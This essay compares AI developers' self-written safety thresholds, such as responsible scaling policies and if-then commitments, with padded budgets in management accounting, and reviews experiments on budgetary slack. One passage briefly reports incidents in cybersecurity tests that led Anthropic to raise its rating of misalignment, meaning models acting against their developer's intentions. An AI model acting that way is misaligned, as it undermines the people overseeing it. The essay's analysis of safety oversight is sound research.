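# Budgetary slack in safety thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

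## How AI safety thresholds came to resemble self-set budgets

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on how they will handle severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. These policies, known as safety frameworks, usually rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The companies largely write the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results themselves. Management accountants have studied a similar arrangement for decades, in which managers help set the budget targets on which their employer will judge them. Managers who help set a target tend to be more committed to it, but they also have a reason to make it easy. Accountants call this padding budgetary slack. Because the two arrangements are similar, AI developers may pad their thresholds too.

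### The if-then commitment

A capability threshold is the "if" in an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment, or even development, until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the primer and helped develop the idea in 2023, examines in detail the case of a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

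Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that could guide a novice through the work would remove the shortage of expertise. Karnofsky therefore puts the threshold at the point where a malicious person with a college education, but no deep knowledge of the subject, would have a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of succeeding with the model's help. Once a model is that capable, the developer may offer it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could strip out the safeguards. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

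Nobody can test for this ability directly, since the decisive experiment would have novices try to produce and release a weapon. Developers use substitutes instead. Some are laboratory trials with harmless materials, but when Karnofsky wrote, most were quick sets of questions that were easier than the real task. A model that does badly on an easy test probably lacks the harder ability, but one that does well may not have it either. Karnofsky proposes applying the safeguards when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has reached it. The gap between that point and the threshold is a safety margin, which makes the rule stricter. A developer with its own framework chooses the threshold, the tests and the size of the gap.

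Companies have made these choices differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects their wordings. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a threshold (since replaced) that a model met if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. OpenAI's threshold was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's was additional expected harm "at severe scale". Whoever applies these thresholds has to judge how much help is significant or meaningful.

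Vague or not, thresholds of this sort have accompanied real precautions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how all three companies put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon.

### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said it had wanted to force itself to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and had hoped that rivals would copy the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

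Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They should seek "input from trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, but they do not need anyone's approval.

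The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025. In the latest count, *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of these documents and found that twelve developers had published one. METR had also counted twelve in December 2025: the three pioneers, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Some companies that signed in Seoul have yet to publish a framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, was still urging two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), to publish a full one.

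Not every framework contains the full if-then commitment. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger point. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, so it is not a neutral observer. But Anthropic's own account of its February 2026 revision is consistent with this claim, since the policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Karnofsky's if-then form therefore fits the frameworks of 2023 and 2024 better than it fits some of their successors.

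### How a manager pads a budget

Participative budgeting is a process in which the people who must meet a target help to set it. For example, suppose a plant manager expects her plant to make 100 units next month, but proposes 85 when the head of her division asks for a budget figure. If he agrees, 85 becomes the target against which the company will judge her month. Accountants call the division head the superior and the plant manager the subordinate. Her private information is what she knows about her machines, suppliers and staff that he does not. The 15-unit difference between what she expects and what she proposes is slack.

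Suppose the company pays her a bonus for reaching the target. If a breakdown cuts her output from 100 units to 90, she misses a target of 100 but still meets a target of 85. The lower target also lets her ease off in months without breakdowns. The company, meanwhile, may order too little material or turn away customers the plant could have served, and it pays a bonus for a result that she thought she could beat.

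Companies still ask managers to help set their own targets, because a division head who sets the figure alone has to guess what the plant can do, and a manager who had no say in a target may feel little obligation to reach it. Accounting researchers have found that participation adds slack in some settings and reduces it in others, depending on such things as how the company pays its managers. The division head can also guard against slack by refusing the manager's figure, bargaining over it, comparing it with last year's output or with a similar plant, or imposing a number himself.

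### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

An AI developer takes the plant manager's place in the comparison, and its thresholds and required safeguards take the place of the production target.

| | Plant budget | AI safety threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Plant manager | Developer |
| Superior | Division head | Often nobody with power to reject the target |
| Target | Units to produce | Capability threshold, with the safeguards it requires |
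| Private information | What the plant can make | What the model can do and how hard the developer tested it |
| An easy target | A low number | A high or vague threshold, or undemanding safeguards |
| Result of missing it | Lost bonus | Costly safeguards or a delayed release; a broken promise if the developer provides neither |

The two cases differ most in the entry for the superior. The division head can reject 85 units, and has good reason to, because slack costs the company he works for. Under the Seoul commitments, a government may advise a developer on its thresholds but has no veto. A board or safety committee inside the company might fill the superior's role instead. In its July 2026 index, however, the Future of Life Institute called on OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt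 a deployment independently of the executives. Even a strong board would share the company's interest in releasing its models. The people with the most to lose from a lenient threshold are largely members of the public, who take no part in setting it.

Developers have more room to pad their thresholds than plant managers have to pad their budgets, but they do not necessarily pad more. They have no superior to pay them a bonus for staying under their own threshold, which removes part of the motive found in budgeting. A developer that regrets a strict threshold can also rewrite it, whereas a plant manager usually cannot change her target and so has more need to build in slack beforehand. What accountants have learned from subordinates bargaining with superiors may therefore apply to AI only in part.

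Crossing a safety threshold also differs from missing a budget target. A plant manager who misses her target has done worse than she committed to, whereas a developer whose model crosses a threshold has not yet broken a commitment. The developer must then strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back, and it breaks its commitment only if it goes ahead without the safeguards. Even then, the penalty is mainly damage to its reputation, plus whatever the few existing laws impose. The pressure to be lenient therefore comes more from the expense of safeguards and the delay than from fear of a bad appraisal.

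The plant manager also knows what figure she really expects, whereas a developer may have no firm estimate of its model's risk. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, in part because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer in this position knows more than outsiders do, since it has the model and the test results. Yet without a firm private estimate, it could set a lenient threshold in good faith. This makes padding harder to define and prove for a threshold than for a budget.

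### The argument for expecting padding

The comparison gives an argument in five steps. The first four are claims about AI developers that evidence can support or undermine, and the fifth is an inference by analogy with budgeting.

1. Those bound by the thresholds write them. The Seoul commitments left this task to the companies, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, conclude that the companies have gone about it ad hoc, with limited justification for the levels they chose.

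2. They gain from lenient ones. A lenient threshold puts off the expense of safeguards and lets a model reach customers sooner. Competition adds to the gain: Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker conditions, the others come under pressure to match it. Developers have interests on the other side as well, since a catastrophe caused by its own model could ruin a company.

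3. They know more than those who check. Companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for an outsider to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

4. Little else restrains them. Most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary in early 2026, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. Karnofsky, for all his support for if-then commitments, did not expect voluntary ones to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run. This is perhaps the most disputable step. Reputation, employees, outside reviewers and the new laws may all restrain a developer to some degree, and the precautions of 2025 show that developers sometimes choose the costlier course when their tests are unclear.

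5. So outsiders should expect padding. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) describes a similar danger without the budgeting analogy: companies may underestimate risks, "whether intentionally or unintentionally", in order to stay below a threshold. If the first four steps hold, the budgeting analogy makes padding likely across the industry as a whole, but it cannot show that any particular developer has padded any particular threshold.

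## What counts as slack in a safety threshold

To show that a developer has padded a particular threshold, someone would need to know both the published trigger and the danger level. The published trigger is the threshold stated in the developer's policy. The danger level is the point at which, according to the developer's own best evidence, its existing safeguards stop being adequate. Slack is the published trigger minus the danger level. If slack is positive, a model can become too capable for the existing safeguards before the policy requires the developer to act.

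This definition compares a threshold with what the developer had reason to believe, and the developer may have been wrong. A threshold can therefore be dangerously high without containing slack. It can also contain a lot of slack and never lead to harm, for instance if nobody with bad intentions uses the model.

### Trigger, test and safeguards

Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. (The scale and its numbers are invented.) Its scientists have good evidence that the current safeguards stop being adequate at 60, but the company publishes a trigger of 75. The trigger has 15 points of slack.

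The company also uses a test that reads 10 points low, and the scientists know it. Perhaps they give the model one attempt at each question, although a determined attacker would make dozens. A model must then have a true ability of 85 to score 75, so the rule acts at 85, and the total slack is 25 points:

slack = published trigger + known shortfall of the test − danger level = 75 + 10 − 60 = 25

The 10 points in the test are harder to spot than the 15 in the trigger. The company can change its test without changing its published policy, and an outsider who learned of the scientists' figure of 60 would still count only 15 points. The test's shortfall is slack only because the scientists know about it. If they had good reason to think the test was accurate, the shortfall would be an error.

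The sum also assumes that the safeguards required at the trigger are strong enough for the model that reaches it. Suppose instead that the scientists expect the new safeguards to be adequate only up to a true ability of 80, and that the rule requires nothing more until a model reaches 95. A model at 85 would get the new safeguards and still have too little protection. Weak safeguards therefore appear as slack at the next step of the rule, here 95 minus 80, or 15 points. A developer could publish a strict trigger and regain the slack by requiring weak safeguards.

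### Margins, errors and corrections

A safety margin is negative slack. If the scientists put the danger level at 60 and the company publishes a threshold of 50, an accurate test triggers the rule 10 points early. A test that reads too low can eliminate that margin. If the threshold is 55 and the test reads 10 points low, the rule takes effect at a true level of 65, so an apparent margin of 5 points is actually 5 points of slack.

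Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a case in which the company acted before a test result reached its threshold. In a trial, people spent two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times, but it gave the model stronger safeguards anyway. The 63 percent score had an error range of 13 percentage points either way, or about 2 to 3 times the internet-only score, so the trial could not show that the model was below the threshold.

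An honest error doesn't count as slack, however much damage it does. If the scientists' evidence points to 75, the company publishes 75, and the danger really starts at 60, the public is as exposed as it would be under a trigger padded by 15 points. But the remedies differ, because better science would fix the error but wouldn't stop a company that already has the right figure from publishing a different one.

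Over-optimism is harder to classify, because an optimistic developer sincerely believes its lenient number. The test is whether the developer's evidence supports that number. A developer whose results could support anything from 60 to 75 is being optimistic if it chooses 75. If the results clearly support 60 but its managers have convinced themselves that 75 is right, the 15 points are slack, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Outsiders can apply this test without knowing what the managers intended, but they need access to the developer's files.

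A developer may also raise a trigger for good reason. If new experiments show that the existing safeguards hold up to 70, moving the trigger from 60 to 70 adds no slack. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy says that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that developers must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he wants much stronger grounds for a change than companies now require, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

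The table sets these cases side by side, again with invented numbers.

| Case | Danger level on the developer's evidence | Rule acts at | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| Safety margin | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Honest error | 75 (in truth 60) | 75 | 0 |
| Justified correction | 70 (previously 60) | 70 | 0 |
| Vague rule | 60 | Depends on who applies it | Unknown |

### What outsiders can see

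Outsiders can read the published trigger in the developer's policy, but the danger level, if anyone has worked it out, is in test logs, internal memos and the opinions of staff. Outsiders can therefore rarely calculate the gap between the two, and have to rely on indirect signs. Staff may also disagree about the danger level, in which case slack is clear only when the trigger is above any figure the evidence could support.

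One sign of slack is a change in the rule. Anthropic posts dated versions of its policy with changes marked, including three that took effect between late April and early July 2026. These show readers that a trigger has changed, but not whether the company's evidence changed too. The timing of a change can also suggest slack. In August 2025, xAI published a final framework without the specific thresholds in its draft, a month after releasing a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

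The direction of a developer's mistakes is another clue. Honest errors should make a model look too dangerous about as often as too safe, so a company that keeps finding errors that made its models look too safe is probably either padding or optimistic. One or two such errors prove little, though. Errors in that direction may also be more common even among honest developers, because testers can easily fail to draw out an ability a model has but can hardly draw out one it lacks.

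Reviewers with access to internal material can get closer to the private estimate. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unpublished supplement that included an internal review of its February report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. An internal review might contain a private estimate, and if that estimate put the risk higher than the published report did, the difference would be evidence of slack. But these reviewers depend on what the company shares.

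### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

Even someone with all of a developer's files would need to know what the developer means by "adequate". That depends on its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A developer might accept a chance of less than 1 percent a year that its models cause more than $500 million in damage. A developer that accepts ten times that risk can honestly put its danger level higher. If a developer never states its tolerance, it can choose a trigger first and then pick a tolerance to fit.

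Few developers have stated a safety threshold in a form that outsiders can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026) graded twelve companies' published frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. It scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the four areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

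Of the twelve companies, Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Almost all the others scored below 10. None combined the severity of a harm with the probability it would accept, and none documented how it had arrived at a tolerance.

Some developers did describe the harm itself. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For certain kinds of misuse, xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's figures are far higher, but that doesn't amount to slack, because the two companies may differ about what is tolerable. Neither says what probability of such harm it considers unacceptable.

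The marks are also low in all three places where slack can sit:

- **Trigger:** Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their triggers. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI was an exception in one area, with a trigger for AI self-improvement that compares the speed of progress with that of 2024.
- **Safeguards:** No company scored above 10 percent for giving a measurable standard for its protections against misuse. Such a standard might say that attempts to get around them must succeed less than 1 percent of the time.
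- **Test:** Five companies scored zero for explaining how their testers would match the effort of a real attacker, although OpenAI scored 90 percent.

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately demanding benchmark, and they judged Anthropic on a version of its policy that it has since replaced. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

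A more basic limit is that they marked whether a company had made a commitment, without judging whether it was any good. As they point out, a company could score well for defining its thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. A low score therefore shows how little a company has published that anyone could check for slack, rather than how much slack its thresholds contain.

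### Whether vagueness is itself slack

By the definition above, a vague rule has no measurable slack, because it gives no published figure from which to subtract the danger level. But vagueness is arguably slack that the developer can add later. A company that promises to act when a model gives "significant" help can wait for the test results and then decide what "significant" means. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave the final decision to company leadership, and use phrases such as "as appropriate" even for the decision to pause development.

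Some of this vagueness is also avoidable. A company that matched the best commitment among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. At least one company, Google DeepMind, has replaced a figure with a phrase. Its framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research. The 2025 version drops the example and makes the comparison with "historical rates".

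The argument against precise triggers is that they give a false impression of knowledge if nobody knows at what score a model becomes dangerous. The marks offer some support for this view. The best commitments from all twelve companies combined would score only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk, the area that includes tolerances and triggers, compared with 75 percent on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance from older industries but may still have to invent ways of measuring AI risk.

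A policy that is precise in one place may also not be rigorous in others. xAI had one of the best marks for stating a tolerance but the worst of all twelve, 5 percent, for its commitments on safeguards and monitoring. A developer can also read a vague rule strictly. Mowshowitz says he no longer takes these documents literally in either direction. He would expect a developer to find a way around the rule if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, but to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically had not.

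The disagreement depends largely on whether the developer had a more precise figure when it published the vague one. If its scientists were working with 60 and the policy said "significant", the wording hid something the company knew and left it free to act at 75. If they had no figure, the wording accurately described their ignorance. Even then, the rule can acquire slack if the company later reads it more leniently than its evidence allows. Vagueness is not slack in itself, but it gives a developer room for slack, and outsiders have reason to distrust it.

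### The corrected risk rating

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe involving known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it said the rating should have been "low", meaning a higher risk, which at first sight looks like padding in the original assessment.

The rating depended on filters that block dangerous answers. The February report lists users whom Anthropic had exempted from the filters, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, government staff with security clearances and a few hundred others. It does not mention the contractors who chat with the models and rate their answers. The filters did not run on the contractors' platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026),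 which quotes at length from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many received no screening that would stop even the attackers of modest means whom this risk category covers.

Anthropic later had a model search the contractors' side of every conversation. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it saw an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

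This looks like an error because Anthropic apparently did not know about the gap when it published the February rating. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so no record reached the people who might have noticed. Anthropic says that in February it had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk. It had also been willing to disclose other large exemptions, so it had no obvious reason to hide this one. If so, the rating matched the evidence the company had at the time and contained no slack.

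The error was still careless. In the February report, Anthropic said that it periodically reviewed its models across the places where people used them. It also sent identical test prompts through its own service and those of Amazon and Google to check that the filters worked everywhere. The same check on the contractor platforms would probably have exposed the gap. The company had also written that it would consider a filter outage worse than a publicly known trick for bypassing the filters, and that it expected such outages to be rare.

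In August, Anthropic also changed its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, but for a different reason. It was one of two ratings, out of four, that worsened, neither beyond "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A rating more cautious than the company's own arguments support is closer to a safety margin than to slack. Senior staff reportedly argued on both sides of the decision, so a company that wants to publish its honest estimate may first have to decide whose estimate to use.

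The innocent reading of the February rating could be overturned by evidence of when someone at Anthropic first learned of the contractor gap. If a message or security review from before the report's publication showed that the people responsible for the rating knew the filters were off, or knew how weak the vendors' screening was and left it out, then they published a lower risk than their evidence supported. A record of someone proposing to check the platforms and being told not to would be more ambiguous, because a company that avoids looking has no firm estimate to depart from, though it may have a good idea of what it would find. Finding more gaps that all made the risk look smaller would also count against the company.

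Nearly all the evidence for an honest mistake currently comes from Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's shareholders, can request an outside review of the reports, but had not done so when the August report came out.

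## What budgeting research found about padded targets

Outsiders can rarely compare an AI developer's thresholds with what its staff privately believe. Accounting researchers can make the equivalent comparison for budgets in a laboratory. They measure how much a person can produce, ask that person to propose a target, and subtract the target from the measured capacity. They have repeatedly found that people pad their targets when doing so earns them more money, but on average by much less than would earn them the most. Managers in real companies sometimes pad less when they have more say in their budgets.

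### From factories to the laboratory

In *The Impact of Budgets on People* (1952), Chris Argyris studied how factory supervisors reacted to budgets, which many saw as a way for management to pressure them. *The Impact of People on Budgets* (1970), by Michael Schiff and Arie Lewin, dealt with what managers do to a budget when they help write it, including building in slack. Onsi (1973) found that managers created slack in both good and bad years to protect against difficult conditions.

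Superiors sometimes knowingly allow slack. Merchant's field research, published in 1989, suggested that they may do so to encourage coordination, motivation and innovation. A division with a little money to spare can try out an idea or absorb a bad month. Slack is harder to defend in a safety threshold, where it consists of extra risk to the public.

Field researchers had trouble measuring slack because a manager who pads a budget has no reason to reveal the honest figure. Experimenters avoided this problem by choosing tasks so simple that they could work out the honest figure themselves.

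### Why a low target pays

Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, used a pay rule that shows the incentive in a very simple form. In each round of work, a participant earned:

pay = $1.35 + $0.05 × (output − budget), if output is at least as high as the budget

pay = $1.35, if output is lower

Someone who expects to make 15 units, and does, earns $1.35 with an honest budget of 15, $1.60 with a budget of 10, and $2.10 with a budget of zero. Lowering the budget by one unit earns her the same extra five cents as making one more unit, but without the work. If she cares only about money, she should set her budget at zero.

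Under this rule, zero is the best budget for everyone, however they feel about risk. Attitudes to risk matter when a higher target also brings a higher reward. Suppose the plant manager makes 100 units in nine months out of ten, and 85 in the tenth, when a machine breaks down. (The figures are invented.) The company pays her $10 for each unit in her target, but only if she meets it. With a target of 100, she earns $1,000 in nine months and nothing in the tenth, an average of $900 a month. With a target of 85, she earns $850 every month.

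A manager who cares only about her average income will propose 100. A risk-averse manager may propose 85, giving up $50 a month on average for a guaranteed bonus. Her output averages 98.5 units, so a target of 85 contains 13.5 units of slack. If the machine broke down in two months out of ten, a target of 100 would earn only $800 a month on average, and even a manager who didn't mind risk would earn more by proposing 85. Managers therefore pad their targets more when their work is less predictable, as well as when they are more risk-averse.

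Private information also matters, because a division head who had the plant's production records could refuse a target of 85. Even if he couldn't refuse it, the manager might be embarrassed to propose it. Researchers therefore expected people to pad more when their superiors knew less.

### The effect that Young did not find

In 1985, S. Mark Young tested both predictions in an experiment. Participants did a simple production task and chose the standard by which he would judge their work. Some had private information about how much they could produce, while others had a superior who knew it too.

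As predicted, risk aversion was an important influence on how much slack people created. Private information did not have the predicted effect. According to Stevens, who reviews the early experiments, people whose superior knew their ability did not create significantly less slack than those who could keep it to themselves.

Young did find slight evidence of the expected effect in how participants said they felt. Those whose superior knew their ability felt more social pressure to state it truthfully, and those who felt more pressure created less slack. A superior's knowledge may therefore reduce padding mainly by making people uncomfortable about it. If so, knowledge alone may do little where people don't care what the superior thinks of them.

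Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988) compared a pay scheme that rewards slack with a truth-inducing scheme, under which participants earn the most by setting an honest target. The truth-inducing scheme reduced slack, but only among participants with private information.

These experiments also left unexplained why people padded so little. In another experiment from 1988, Waller used a pay rule under which a budget of zero paid best, yet participants set their budgets at 80 percent of their estimated performance on average, taking only a fifth of the available padding. Some researchers suspected that people disliked lying, but there were more ordinary explanations. Experimenters had counted the participants' output in person, so the participants may have felt watched. The early experiments also lasted only one to three rounds, perhaps too few for everyone to work out which budget paid best.

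### Reputation and conscience

Stevens designed his experiment to separate these explanations. He recruited 52 accounting students and had them turn two-digit numbers into letters on a computer, using a key in which 65 stood for A and 90 for Z. Six correct letters made one unit. After two practice rounds, the students worked five paid rounds of three minutes each and chose a budget before each one. The experimenter, who played their manager, said the company would like them to set budgets at their forecasts but they were free to choose any figure. The experimenter had to accept whatever they chose.

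One group of students had to show him each budget together with their output from the previous round, so he could easily spot padding. A second group had to show him only the budget. A third showed him nothing and used identification numbers instead of names, so nobody could connect them with their choices.

By the final round, slack averaged 41 percent of expected output. The students were making about 15 units each, so a typical budget was about 9 units and typical pay was about $1.66. A budget of zero would have paid $2.10. Slack averaged 60 percent among students who showed the manager nothing, 26 percent among those who showed him only their budget, and 36 percent among those who showed him both their budget and their past output. Only the difference between 60 and 26 percent was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no firm evidence that showing the manager past output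 made any difference once he could see the budget.

Afterwards, the students rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first, about reputation, was that they cared whether the manager thought their budgets suited their ability. The second, about ethics, was that a budget well below the forecast would have been unethical.

| What the manager saw | Average slack | Concern for reputation | Ethical concern |
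|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and past output | 36% | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Budget only | 26% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Nothing | 60% | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Concern for reputation fell as the manager saw less, although the differences were just short of statistical significance, and ethical concern hardly changed. With other factors held constant, each extra point on the reputation scale was associated with about 5 percentage points less slack, and each extra point on the ethics scale with about 7 percentage points less. Stevens concluded that reputation restrains people only when someone else can see what they do, while ethics is an internal restraint.

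Stevens acknowledges that the students gave these ratings after the experiment, when someone who had just set a budget of zero had a reason to decide that there was nothing unethical about it. A personality questionnaire from the day before avoids this problem. Among the 18 students whom nobody could observe, those who had scored higher on a sense of responsibility to others padded less. But that group is small, and the link was weak across all 52 students.

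Conscience may also weaken with practice. In the group that showed the manager nothing, more and more students chose the maximum slack over the rounds, and average slack was still rising when the experiment ended. Students might have shown much less restraint in a longer experiment.

People who disapprove of padding may still do it. In a 2011 study, Hobson, Mellon and Stevens asked participants at the end of a budgeting experiment what they thought of significant slack. Participants whose pay rule rewarded slack had built up a fairly large amount of it, yet on average they judged it unethical, while those paid under a truth-inducing scheme did not judge it so. The researchers suggest that people saw padding as a moral question only when honesty cost them money.

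People may pad a budget less when they have to answer for it, even if they keep their private information. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Effect of Accountability Pressure and Perceived Levels of Honesty* (2021), participants with private information created the most slack without accountability pressure and the least with it.

### Giving up money to report honestly

In Stevens's experiment, a student could set a low budget partly because they were unsure how the next round would go. *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001) used a setting in which managers asked headquarters for money to cover a production cost that only the managers had information about. Headquarters always paid the amount requested, and the managers kept whatever was left over. The managers often asked for less than the maximum, giving up money they could have had. The usual interpretation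 is that people value honesty as well as wealth, and will trade some of one for the other.

Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, used a similar setting to study what happens when a colleague shares the gain. They divided 174 undergraduates into managers and assistants. In each of six rounds, a manager learned the exact production cost, which lay between 4,000 and 6,000 units of a make-believe currency, and then reported any figure from the true cost up to 6,000. The managers had no surprises to allow for, so any padding was an overstatement. Headquarters was fictional, and the managers knew it would never learn the true cost.

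Some managers kept all the padding, while others split it equally with their assistants. Church and colleagues adjusted the exchange rate so that every 100 units of padding were worth about 83 cents to the manager in both cases. Managers who kept everything took 81 percent of the padding available, and those who shared took 90 percent. Both groups roughly doubled their base pay of $8.33. The difference in padding was modest, and in the main analysis it was significant only on a test that assumed its direction in advance.

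Generosity doesn't seem to explain how much the managers who shared padded. To test this, Church and colleagues let another 23 managers choose whether to keep 50 or 80 percent of the padding. These managers kept 80 percent in 106 of 136 choices, but they padded about as much as the others who shared. Church and colleagues think the assistant's share gave managers an excuse, because they could tell themselves they were padding for someone else's benefit.

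Of the 44 managers who shared the gain from padding with an assistant, 43 said afterwards that the assistant would have preferred an inflated budget. In a second experiment, Church and colleagues checked this belief by asking 45 assistants, before the managers reported, what they wanted. Seventeen said that the manager should not inflate the budget at all, and none asked for the maximum. Some assistants may have wanted to look good, but the managers in the first experiment had probably still overestimated how much padding their assistants wanted.

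Managers whose assistants said they wanted an honest report took 38 percent of the available padding. The share was 77 percent when the assistants said they favoured padding, and 75 percent when managers learned nothing about the assistants' preferences. The assistants had no power over the managers and would have gained from the padding, so the managers risked nothing by ignoring them.

Simply being seen had much less effect. In the first experiment, some assistants saw both the true cost and the manager's report, but this didn't restrain managers who kept all the money, contrary to what Church and colleagues expected. The managers said they cared little about what the assistants thought of them, perhaps because they were strangers and would remain anonymous. A silent witness may therefore discourage padding less than a colleague who objects beforehand.

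Pressure from superiors can also increase slack. *Empirical Budgeting Research in Accounting Journals* (Batt, 2025) summarises a 2006 experiment in which Davis and colleagues pressured management accountants to add slack against explicit company policy. Almost half gave in, although most participants described creating the slack as unfair, unjust and contrary to their duties. Those who gave in felt less responsible for the budget than those who refused.

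Padding varied widely between experiments. The table shows average padding as a share of the most that participants could have taken.

| Experiment | Condition | Share of possible padding taken |
|---|---|---|
| Waller | Experimenter counts the output | 20% |
| Stevens | Manager sees the budget only | 26% |
| | Manager sees the budget and past output | 36% |
| | Manager sees nothing | 60% |
| Church and colleagues, first experiment | Manager keeps all the gain | 81% |
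| | Colleague shares the gain | 90% |
| Church and colleagues, second experiment | Colleague shares the gain and wants honesty | 38% |
| | Colleague shares the gain and wants padding | 77% |
| | Colleague shares the gain, wishes unknown | 75% |

The experiments are only roughly comparable because their tasks, pay and participants differed, but a range from 20 to 90 percent still makes it hard to call any amount of padding normal. Padding tended to be heavier where nobody could detect it and no real person stood to lose. Even then, it was far from universal. In every group and round of Stevens's experiment, some students took as much slack as they could and others as little as possible.

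### When participation goes with less padding

Researchers who surveyed working managers have not consistently found that managers with more say in their targets pad them more. That pattern would be expected if padding requires a say in the target. Onsi (1973) argued that participation makes managers less likely to create slack, and Collins (1978) found no significant relationship between participation and slack.

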